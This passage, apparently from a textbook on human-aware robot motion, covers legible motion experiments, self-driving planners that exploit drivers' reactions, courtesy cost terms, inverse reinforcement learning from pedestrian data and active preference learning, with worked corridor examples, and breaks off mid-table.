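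In the 2015 study by Dragan and colleagues, 18 people worked beside a robot arm to fill tea orders, rather than watching it on video. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to guess which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people identified the cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 12 of the 18 preferred the legible version. Total task time did not differ significantly, partly because some people guessed early and then looked back to check. The experiment also gave every motion the same duration, so the robot took no extra time to follow the longer legible path. A robot already moving at its top speed would need more time for that path.

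People in the tea study also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the direct one. But when 16 other people watched videos without having to guess the goal, about 70% chose the direct motion as closer to what they expected. People who find a motion easy to work with seem to come to believe they expected it, so a questionnaire about predictability after a shared task partly measures how well the task went.

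### Signalling a side in a hallway

A pedestrian in a corridor needs to know which side the robot will pass on. The robot usually has only one place to go, which the pedestrian can see, whereas a robot arm may have several cups to choose from. Routes A and B in the corridor example lead to the same end, so a reward for making the destination clear adds the same amount to both.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested this with 45 people in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide. Each person walked back and forth placing stickers while a wheeled robot came the other way at about 0.33 metres per second under five different controllers. The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and robot had settled into courses that left a comfortable gap, and what share of the avoiding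 the robot did.

| What the robot signalled | Settled before closest approach (s) | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| The side emerging from both parties' motion | 1.63 | 23% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 19% |
| A side fixed at random | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 9% |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. The row for the robot that chose a side at random is the most informative, because that robot ignored both the person's preference and local custom, yet encounters still settled about a second earlier than with no signal. But people did not rate it as more competent, and some complained that it didn't adapt to them. Only the two adaptive controllers earned higher ratings. A robot that swings aside to show its intention also gets out of the way, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge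 that they cannot fully separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the extra room.

Another 45 people did the task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive controllers again settled encounters earlier, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds compared with 0.81 for no signal, but the distracted walkers' ratings no longer differed between controllers. A designer relying only on questionnaires would have missed the effect of legibility on people looking at their phones.

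The corridor example can include a term of this kind. Suppose that early in the approach, an observer would assign probability P to the side on which the robot will actually pass, where P is 0.6 on route A and 0.9 on route B, which swings out further. If the robot minimizes travel time plus v × (1 − P), with no term for personal space, the total is 10 + 0.4v for route A and 11 + 0.1v for route B. The robot therefore takes the wider route once v exceeds about 3.3 seconds.

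Motion may still be a weak signal compared with words. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online clips of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. With no signal, viewers were right about 14% of the time, roughly chance with six possible answers. Leaning, crouching and similar body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%. The researchers hadn't optimised the movements for legibility, and they warn that video may overstate how well text and speech work, because on a real street noise can make speech hard to hear and a bad viewing angle can make text hard to read.

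Legible motion can also help the person who is steering. In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot control a motion together while the robot infers the person's goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the robot exaggerate its motion towards the inferred goal, so that the user can see whether it is right and stop steering sooner. This cut users' effort by 47% in simulation and 27% in physical trials, with substantial variation between people.

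### Planners that count on people giving way

Even with the best controller in the hallway, people did about three-quarters of the avoiding, though the robot's slowness limited how much it could do. A planner that can predict that people will move out of the way will take advantage of it, and a robot can use its model of an observer to the person's disadvantage. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception, because a robot that can raise the probability an observer assigns to its true goal can also raise the probability of a false one.

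Self-driving cars brought the problem into the open. Their planners traditionally predicted where other cars would go and kept out of the way, which made them defensive. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, replaced the fixed prediction with a model of how a driver responds. The planner first learns a reward function R_H from examples of human driving. For each plan u_R that the car might follow, it computes the driver's best response and then scores the two together:

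u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

chosen plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

In simulation, the car merged in front of a driver to reach its own goal faster. It also blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. Ten licensed drivers then met the car in a driving simulator, and they slowed down, changed lanes or went first as planned. In those trials, the researchers had explicitly rewarded the car for its effect on the driver, for example by penalising the human's speed. The trials therefore show that a car can change how real people drive when it is rewarded for doing so, but the car merged for its own benefit only in runs with a modelled driver.

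The reward permits the merge because R_H appears only in the line that predicts the driver and has no weight in R_R. R_R therefore doesn't fall when the driver brakes hard, or when the car risks a collision that the model predicts the driver will prevent. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, with the human as the follower. The driver in this model always adapts to the car's plan, so if a real driver is looking at the radio, the plan may leave no safety margin.

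There is still a reasonable case for such planners. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found that planning around drivers' reactions was more efficient than treating drivers as moving obstacles. Their car could also inch forward at an intersection to learn whether the other driver would let it through. A car that makes a speeding driver slow down may benefit everyone. But the mathematics doesn't distinguish influence that helps people from influence that only helps the robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward and changes how the person behaves, whether or not the person ends up better off.

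### Charging the robot for the trouble it causes

The most direct repair is to give the person's cost a weight of its own. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term:

cost = C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_H is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much courtesy counts. Subtracting C_alt avoids penalising the car for delays it didn't cause. Taking the maximum with zero means the car gets no bonus for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. As λ rose in simulated lane changes, the car left a larger gap, and when the human was driving fast enough, it merged behind instead of in front. The term also made the model's trajectories closer to those of real drivers in recorded traffic, which suggests that people already give some weight to other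 drivers' inconvenience.

In the corridor, the robot with w = 4 took route A, at a cost of 11.33 against 11.67 for route B, because it predicted that the person would step back. Suppose that stepping back and waiting takes the person 2 seconds, and that route B does not delay them. If each second of the person's delay adds λ to the robot's cost, route A's total becomes 11.33 + 2λ, and the robot takes route B for any λ above 1/6. It only has to value the person's time at slightly more than a sixth of its own.

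The robot's behavior depends heavily on the alternative chosen for C_alt. Sun and colleagues try three: the robot car is absent, it does whatever suits the human best, or it carries on as it was. In one simulated encounter, a human wanted to turn right as the robot car approached. The robot car gave way with either of the first two baselines but went first with the third, since carrying on at the same speed caused no *additional* inconvenience. With the third baseline, the courtesy term would also be zero for a corridor robot already rolling down route A, because the person would have had to step back anyway. This baseline therefore doesn't penalize a robot that starts out pushy for staying that way.

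The term also protects only the people whose costs it includes. Sun and colleagues note that, under the second baseline, the robot car might block another road user to make space for the human it is being courteous to.

A stricter fix is to prevent the person's retreat from improving the robot's score. The planner can score each route as if the person kept walking straight ahead, which returns route A's score to 12.67 and makes the robot choose route B. Or it can reject any plan that is safe only if somebody else gives way. Both rules remove the incentive to push, but they bring back some of the excessive caution that Sadigh and colleagues set out to correct. A car that never relies on others to make room may wait a long time to join a busy lane.

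The courtesy term still allows that option, but it needs a cost function for the person. Sun and colleagues assume the car already has one, and Sadigh and colleagues estimate a single set of weights from recorded driving and apply it to every driver. If a pedestrian with a bad hip finds stepping back far harder than the cost function predicts, the robot's penalty for making her do it will be too small.

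## Inferring the reward from how people move

Like the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues, a robot's own reward can also come from recordings of human behaviour. People balance speed against courtesy many times a day. Someone late for a meeting still steps around a stranger in a corridor, and the extra time this takes is evidence of how much she values courtesy relative to speed, which she could not state as a weight herself.

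In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving to argue that reward functions are hard to write by hand. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down those weights, and they report that engineers often tweak a reward by hand until the robot behaves as intended. It is easier to teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating than by describing a reward function.

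### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that observed behaviour would score well on. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave algorithms for the problem and described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

The set of rewards that fit a person's behavior is awkwardly large. It always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good under it. It also contains every positive multiple of a reward that fits, and every version with an added telescoping term that leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a careful person in the corridor always takes route B. Any w above 2 is consistent with her choice, so w = 2.1 and w = 200 fit equally well, but they would lead a robot to behave very differently in a corridor where the detour took ten seconds.

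Abbeel and Ng get around the problem by giving up on finding the true reward. They add up each feature over a run, discounting later values, and average the totals over many runs. The resulting list, μ, is the policy's *feature expectations*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's average score is w·μ. Two policies with nearly the same μ therefore get nearly the same score, whatever the weights are:

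|w·μ(robot) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖μ(robot) − μ(expert)‖ for any w of length at most 1

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin is negligible. It then chooses among the collected policies at random, with probabilities that bring μ close to the expert's. They prove that the algorithm ends after a limited number of rounds and that the resulting robot performs about as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward.

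Suppose ten people walk down the corridor and eight take route B. Their average time is 10.8 seconds and their average intrusion is 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.27. A robot that picks route B with probability 0.8 matches both averages, so it does as well as the people for any w. But it also passes one person in five at 0.4 metres, because people did. If the true w is 4, always taking route B would be better. The guarantee is only that the robot matches people, so it can reproduce their lapses.

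### The maximum-entropy method

Matching averages leaves another ambiguity when there are more than two routes, since many mixtures of routes have the same average features. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) use a principle from statistics to choose the mixture that is as spread out as possible while still matching the observed averages. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the data.

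Let Φ(ξ) be the features of trajectory ξ and Φ̄ their average over the demonstrations. The method looks for probabilities P(ξ) that maximise the entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), subject to two conditions:

Σ P(ξ)Φ(ξ) = Φ̄ and Σ P(ξ) = 1

Attach a multiplier to each condition, θ to the features and c to the total, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero:

−log P(ξ) − 1 + θ·Φ(ξ) + c = 0

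Solving for P(ξ) gives

P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·Φ(ξ))

This is the noisily rational model applied to whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. The multipliers θ that enforce the matching are also the reward weights.

To find θ, choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·Φ̄ − log Z(θ)

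and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

∇L(θ) = Φ̄ − Σ P(ξ | θ)Φ(ξ)

The gradient is the observed features minus the features the model expects. If people keep further away than the current weights predict, the fit increases the penalty for being close. The weights stop changing when the observed and expected features match. If each action has only one possible outcome, L has no local maxima below the global maximum, so gradient ascent will not get stuck at a poor answer.

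In the corridor example, β and the penalty per second are both fixed at 1, so w is the only unknown. Because intrusion lowers the reward, the sign flips, and w should rise while expected intrusion is above the observed 0.27.

| w | P(B) | Expected intrusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | raise w |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | raise w |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.30 | raise w |
| 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.27 | stop |
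| 6 | 0.88 | 0.23 | lower w |

The exact answer comes from setting P(B) to 0.8, which requires w/2 − 1 = ln 4, so w ≈ 4.8.

Ten walks are too few to estimate w precisely. A rough 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 7.9, and the robot would take route A if w were below 2. If all ten people had taken route B, w would have had no finite estimate, because raising it would always have made the data slightly more probable. The fit also attributes to intrusion the effects of anything correlated with it. If eight people took the wide route because of a puddle on the other one, the estimate of w would still be 4.8.

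A robot that plans with the fitted weight, w = 4.8, takes route B every time. Its average intrusion is 0.17, compared with 0.27 for the people it learned from. The model treats the two people who took route A as having made a mistake. If they were in fact in a hurry, the fitted weight is a compromise between two kinds of walker, and the robot always behaves like the kind that takes route B.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers. They recorded 25 drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers only minimise travel time. So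 even taxi drivers seem to care about more than speed, although the model based on travel time alone also matched most of the distance.

Part of the gain came from comparing whole routes. Earlier models applied the noisily rational formula at each junction separately. Suppose one of three equally good routes leaves at the first junction and the other two split later. A junction-by-junction model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. On the same trips, the junction-by-junction model matched 77.3% of the distance.

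### Rewards from pedestrians

Researchers can use recordings of pedestrians to check whether a learned reward describes walking better than hand-written distance zones do. Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues (2014), in *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, used overhead video of two busy places in Zurich. They took 51 walkers from one scene and 28 from the other as experts and fitted a reward to how each moved relative to the nearest person. Using the same planning method, they derived policies from this reward and from a cost based on Hall's personal space. They then checked what speed and turning rate each policy would choose at every step of other pedestrians' walks.

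The learned reward predicted people's movement better than the personal-space cost in all six combinations of training and test scene. With the first scene used for both training and testing, its average error in speed was 0.27 metres per second, against 0.36 for the personal-space cost. The gap was smaller in the other five combinations, down to 0.01, and the errors varied by about 0.2 from moment to moment, so the advantage is consistent but modest. The reward was learned from pairs of walkers, and adding up its values over everyone nearby did not improve the predictions overall and made them worse in several combinations.

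The recordings also show why the zones did poorly. People came as close as half a metre to one another, and those within a metre were usually side by side. Hall's zones describe people who are interacting, but these people were trying to get past each other.

Crowds are harder to model than road networks because people react to each other. The reward therefore has to score everyone's trajectories together, and there are far too many combinations to sum when computing Z. In their work on socially compliant navigation, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) represented trajectories as smooth curves and penalised the inverse square of the distance between people. Gonon and Billard (2023) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* that this line of work keeps the sum manageable by grouping trajectories according to who passes on which side of whom, by computationally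 intensive random sampling, or by both.

Gonon and Billard, at EPFL in Switzerland, assume that each recorded scene is only *locally* optimal, meaning better than small variations on it. Passing on the left and passing on the right can then both be good solutions, even though the paths between them lead to near-collisions. They fit one collective cost for the whole group, with four features: acceleration, deviation from each person's desired speed and direction, closeness between people, and a term that grows steeply as the projected time to collision shrinks. They trained it on 22 scenes from a shopping mall, each 4.8 seconds long.

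They fitted two versions, which differ in how they measure acceleration. After scaling the features to comparable sizes, projected collisions had about 7 times the weight of closeness in one version and about 20 times in the other. This fits the comfort ratings that Jafari and colleagues collected, in which time to collision also mattered slightly more than distance, even though those ratings recorded how people felt rather than where they walked.

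The model was tested on 99 scenes it had not seen from a university campus. If everyone had walked at constant velocity, people would have come within 0.4 metres of each other, centre to centre, 38 times. The recorded people did so twice, and the paths predicted by the two versions of the model did so 0 and 4 times. The model's predictions for the first four seconds were also closer to the recordings than those reported by Kretzschmar and colleagues, whose method is given each person's end point and may be more accurate beyond four seconds.

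The planner did less well on a real robot. Gonon and Billard put it on a robotic wheelchair and ran it five times among pedestrians in a campus corridor, over about 15 metres each time. It finished four runs. In the fifth, the supervisor stopped the robot when it tried to pass between a distracted person standing in its way and another person. One cause was the assumption, built into the collective cost, that everyone does their share of the avoiding. Recorded pedestrians mostly do, but the learned reward had no way to represent someone who doesn't, such as a person reading a phone. In the other encounters, pedestrians generally adapted to the robot more than it adapted to them.

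### Reaching beside a partner, and guiding an arm by hand

People at a workbench are closer together and move in more complicated ways. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, recorded ten pairs of people standing shoulder to shoulder and placing coloured balls on pegs. They described each reach by its smoothness, its departure from a resting posture, and 16 distances between one person's joints and the other's. Because an arm and torso with 23 joint variables can move in too many ways to list, they replaced Z with a sum over random variations on each recorded reach.

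The learned cost predicted the hand's path better than two hand-tuned costs, a cautious one that favored staying far from the partner and one that ignored the partner. On reaches from three pairs of participants, its error for the hand, measured as the mismatch between two paths, was 9.5, against 14.4 for the cautious cost and 10.4 for the one that ignored the partner. For the body's joints as a whole, the cost that ignored the partner predicted best. Mainprice and colleagues conclude that the distances between bodies have little influence on these reaches, and the distance between wrists had none.

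Two people who share a bench let their arms come close because each can feel a bump coming and pull back. A robot arm that planned with weights learned from them would also come close, but it might not be able to pull back in time. Mainprice and colleagues use the learned cost function only to predict the person's movements, and leave the robot's own planning to future work. They tested the predictions on 15 people working beside a PR2, a two-armed robot that followed fixed paths. Even beside a robot, the weights learned from human pairs gave better predictions than both hand-tuned cost functions in every run. Predictions were worst in the first run, when people hesitated, and improved as people got used to the robot.

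Another way to collect demonstrations is to have a person take hold of the robot and move it. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, did this with a robot arm that carried tomatoes past an obstacle. After each demonstration the weights change by

θ ← θ + α[Φ(demonstration) − Φ(robot's own plan)]

where α sets the size of the step. This is the maximum-entropy gradient with the model's expected features replaced by those of a single trajectory, the robot's current best.

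They learn one reward for the path and another for the speed along it, because the two interfere in a single sum. If the robot collects reward at each instant for being in a pleasant region, it can collect more by dawdling there. If it collects reward for moving fast, it can gain by taking a longer path. Avaei and colleagues therefore optimise the path first, then fix it and optimise the timing. The speed reward treats stretches near the obstacle separately from the rest, so a user can ask the arm to slow down there. (At least one participant wanted it to speed up.)

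Fourteen people tried the system and chose their own preferences. Most were satisfied with how the robot applied these in new layouts without further demonstrations, and they spent 16.5 seconds on average physically guiding it. In a second experiment, everyone taught the same three path preferences. The robot's paths in the three layouts differed from people's demonstrations by 14 to 20% of the start-to-goal distance, compared with 23 to 39% for decoy paths that each ignored one preference. Participants also rated the robot's paths higher than the decoys.

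The experiment shows that people can teach an arm quickly when someone has already picked the right features. Avaei and colleagues chose four by hand and had to tune several settings. The obstacle was a bag of tomatoes, so the study provides little evidence about distances to people. They also found that a strong learned preference for staying close to an object could make a path that briefly hits it score highest.

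### Which features a demonstration was about

If a learner works out its own features from raw positions, nobody has to pick them by hand, but the learner has to infer which features mattered in each demonstration. For example, a person might guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug around a laptop, along a curve that happens to pass near somebody's chair. The learner could infer that mugs should avoid laptops, or that they should stay near people. More demonstrations would resolve the ambiguity, but people have to provide them.

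Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, settle it with a sentence. The user says "Stay away from the laptop", and a large language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy objective:

penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|

Here r(s) is the learned reward in state s, and mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. Training penalizes the learned reward for changing in response to any number marked irrelevant. Deleting those numbers is cruder, and it worked badly when the language model marked the wrong ones, because the learner could not recover them.

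If the user says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the detour was meant to avoid. The model's interpretations included the correct one 76% of the time.

In simulation, a method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as Hwang and colleagues' method. They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm from two experts who guided it by hand. When the robot picked the path its learned reward ranked highest, it lost 45% less of the true reward than with the older method. All the tasks were variations on handing over a mug. The researchers name errors in the language model's marking as the main weakness.

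Even a correct marking can also cause a problem near people. If the instruction mentions only the laptop, the marking lists the person's position as irrelevant, and training pushes the reward to ignore that position. This matches the user's literal instruction, but it returns the bystander's weight to zero, so something else has to keep the arm away from her.

Video offers demonstrations that nobody has to perform on a robot. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, filmed a person moving objects around other objects on a tabletop, in seven videos of up to two minutes. Their method doesn't fit reward weights. It measures how far apart the person kept each pair of objects and combines that with a language model's opinion of the pair:

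viability(d) = P(distance below d | safe, this pair) × P(safe | this pair)

and risk falls as viability rises. The first factor comes from the videos. If the person seldom brought a cup within 10 centimetres of a stove, it is small at that distance. The second comes from a language model's ratings of some 60,000 pairs drawn from 338 kinds of household object, adjusted so that it matters less as the objects move apart.

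Suppose a fifth of the filmed distances between a pair of objects were below 10 centimetres, and the language model estimates a 0.4 chance that the pair is safe. The adjustment raises 0.4 to about 0.43, so viability at 10 centimetres is 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.09. The robot trials used a threshold of 0.1, so the planner would keep the objects slightly more than 10 centimetres apart.

Fourteen people rated the riskiness of motions in 16 robot experiments. The risk-field planner got the best possible rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for a human operator steering the robot and 14 and 13 for two neural-network policies trained on about 30 careful demonstrations. The raters judged only risk, which favors a planner that keeps well away from everything, so its lead over the human is not very surprising.

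The method needs only safe examples, so nobody has to film a knife near a hand. But it assumes that the distances people keep reflect caution, and a person may also keep a cup far from a book because the table is large. Chen and colleagues have to assume that, apart from safety and the demands of a task, distances don't depend on what the objects are. They justify this mainly as a way to make the calculation possible.

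### When the robot's body is different

The half-metre gaps in the Zurich recordings suit two people who can both sidestep. A delivery robot that reproduces these gaps may pass too close to be safe, because it is wider than a person, may weigh more, and cannot turn its shoulders to squeeze past.

Gonon and Billard's collision term treats two people as touching when their centres are 0.4 metres apart. For a robotic wheelchair, they raised this distance to 0.6 metres and kept the learned weights, so the wheelchair starts avoiding people earlier, as a wide pedestrian would. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues express human walking as forward speed and turning rate, which a wheeled robot can carry out directly. This makes the motion feasible but doesn't correct the distances the robot keeps from people.

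Guiding the robot by hand, as Avaei and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues do, removes most of the mismatch, because the demonstrator sees the actual arm near the actual obstacle and chooses a distance for that machine. This works for one arm on one table, but nobody can push a delivery robot through enough crowds to cover the situations it will meet. Chen and colleagues measure distances between the carried object and its surroundings. These distances should transfer from people to robots, since hot coffee is just as bad for a laptop when a robot is holding it, but they don't show how close the robot's own elbow may come to a person.

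None of these adjustments changes the weight itself. Enlarging the robot's radius in the corridor changes how much intrusion each route causes, but the weight of 4.8 seconds per unit of intrusion still comes from people passing people. The person the robot passes may mind being brushed by a machine more than by another person, and there is evidence, discussed later, that people do not always want robots to act as people do. Recordings of human walkers cannot be used to estimate the weight for a robot, because they contain no robots.

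## Asking people to compare and correct robot motion

To learn how a robot should pass people, a researcher can show somebody the robot's motion and ask what they think of it. Their answer is then about the actual machine, with its width, weight and noise.

Judging a motion also takes less skill than producing one. Most people could say which of two passes by a delivery robot they would prefer, but few could steer the robot smoothly through the better one, and hardly anyone could state w. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) make this argument for comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, noting that people find it hard to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and hard even to give a motion a numerical score.

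### From an answer to a weight

The noisily rational model gives the probability of each answer for a known weight, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

In the corridor, suppose the robot starts out treating w = 1 and w = 4 as equally likely, with β = 1. A person with w = 4 picks route B 73% of the time, and a person with w = 1 picks it 38% of the time. If the person picks route B, then

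P(w = 4 | B) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

Choosing route B a second time raises the probability to about 0.79. Choosing route A instead lowers it to 0.46, slightly below where it started.

The calculation treats the two answers as independent evidence. Someone who sees the same two routes twice will probably remember her first answer and repeat it, so the second answer should count for less than it does in the formula. A robot should therefore vary its questions. When there are several features, the robot does the same calculation for a large random sample of possible weight lists instead of two values of w.

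### Choosing the next question

Some questions tell the robot much more than others. Sadigh and colleagues had the robot construct each question itself, by *volume removal*. Picture every candidate list of weights with its current probability. An answer multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, so the total shrinks. The robot picks the pair of motions for which it expects the total to shrink most:

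volume removed = average of [1 − P(answer | w)]

where the average covers both the candidate weights and the answers the robot expects. In a driving simulation, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. Its score is highest when the robot can't predict the person's answer at all, and showing the same motion twice makes the answer unpredictable. They prove that a question with identical options achieves the best possible score, though the robot learns nothing from the answer. Volume removal works in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on some other question first. Even then, the options can be nearly identical. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per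 second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Their remedy is to choose the question with the largest expected *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would be unsure which option to choose, so subtracting it makes the robot favour questions that people can answer confidently.

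Suppose the robot can also ask people to compare two routes through a busier corridor, where it passes four people and the intrusion on each adds to the total. The near route passes each person at 0.4 metres. The wide route passes each at 1.0 metre and takes 5 seconds longer.

| Question | P(wide route) if w = 1 | P(wide route) if w = 4 | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
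| The same route twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Routes A and B | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| The busier corridor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Volume removal scores the useless question as highly as the best one, and higher than the choice between routes A and B. Information gain ranks the best question first and the useless one last. The answer to a two-way question can carry at most 1 bit of information, and the choice between routes A and B carries less than a tenth of that. If a person chooses the wide route once in the busier corridor, the probability of w = 4 rises to 0.95.

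The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum gain for each question, in bits, and the robot stops once no available question is expected to reach its minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.05 bits for every question and the person picks the wide route in the busier corridor twice. The second question had an expected gain of 0.16 bits, but a third would have only 0.01, so the robot stops. The mathematics doesn't determine these minimums, so somebody still has to decide how much information justifies taking up a person's time.

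Both methods look only one question ahead. The 2019 paper also stated that a sequence of questions chosen this way by information gain is guaranteed to be nearly as informative as the best possible sequence. In a longer study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), largely the same researchers, say that information gain has no such guarantee. The mathematical property that would provide it does not hold when each question depends on earlier answers, so the support for information gain comes from experiments.

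### How many questions people had to answer

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with real people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a Fetch, a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart when answering these questions.

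To check what the robot had learned, the researchers showed participants two motions in each simulated task, one planned with each learned reward. Participants significantly preferred the motion planned with the reward learned using information gain. The researchers skipped this check on the physical arm because planning the motions would have taken too much computation. Before the experiment, they had asked participants to rank the features in plain language to encourage consistent answers, so people without that preparation might answer less consistently.

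The robot can also let people say that two options are about equal. The model then includes a smallest noticeable difference, δ:

P(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B))]

with the same formula for A, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a nurse with w = 4 would choose route B 50% of the time, route A 12% and "about equal" 38%. Without that option, she would wrongly choose route A 27% of the time. In simulations, the extra option consistently reduced wrong answers.

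An earlier experiment by the same team tested teaching by demonstrations alone against teaching by one demonstration and a series of comparisons. Fifteen people taught the Fetch arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a box. They gave five keyboard demonstrations with the first system, and one demonstration followed by answers to 15 comparison questions with the second. The robot chose these questions by volume removal. It trained on each learned reward in simulation and then performed in layouts it had not seen. People judged that the robot did the task better when taught with questions, and they preferred that system for future use. Many had struggled with the keyboard, and the rewards learned from demonstrations alone sometimes penalised closeness to the box so heavily that the arm never reached for the goal.

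But people did not find the system with questions significantly easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so people waited about 11 minutes for 15 questions. For the later comparison of question types, the computer chose from 500,000 motion pairs generated in advance.

A person can also say why she prefers an option. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added questions about features to the comparisons they used to teach a simulated car people's driving preferences. People preferred the resulting driving to that of a car taught by comparisons alone, and they reported a better experience of teaching it. If the nurse in the corridor picks route B and says she chose it because of the distance, she rules out other explanations that her choice alone would leave open.

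### Preferences without people

All of these methods assume that the designer has listed the right features. A neural network can instead compute a reward for each time step directly from the robot's observations. The choice formula stays the same, and a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible. But a network has far more parameters than four weights, so it needs more comparisons. A typical training set for robot navigation has 2,000 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, labelling them would take one person about five and a half hours.

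Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, remove the person from this step. Their program labels pairs of 15-step clips of a robot moving among simulated pedestrians by three written criteria. If only one clip contains a collision, the other gets a preference of 0.9. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets further towards its goal is preferred, with a label of 0.7 − α. The correction α depends on how much of each clip the robot spends in a danger zone around a pedestrian:

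α = 0.1 × tanh[(risk in preferred clip − risk in other clip) / range of risk in the data]

The fraction inside the brackets can't exceed 1, so α never exceeds 0.08. The clip with more progress therefore always gets a label of at least 0.62, even if the robot gained one centimetre and spent every step in someone's danger zone. In the corridor, these labels would mostly favour route A, because it covers more ground in the same time without a collision. The network may smooth this out somewhat when it averages over many pairs, but the researchers, not pedestrians, chose to rank speed above personal space. The method replaces a hand-written reward with hand-written preferences, which may be easier to write but are no closer to a measurement of what people want.

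Chen, Fu and colleagues tested the learned reward with three algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which learn a policy from recorded runs rather than through new trial and error. They compared the learned reward with a hand-written reward and one trained on human-labelled preferences, using 500 simulated cases with six pedestrians. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal, with the average travel time in brackets.

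| Algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human-labelled preferences | Labels from written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% (11.95 s) | 93.2% (11.10 s) | 94.6% (11.37 s) |
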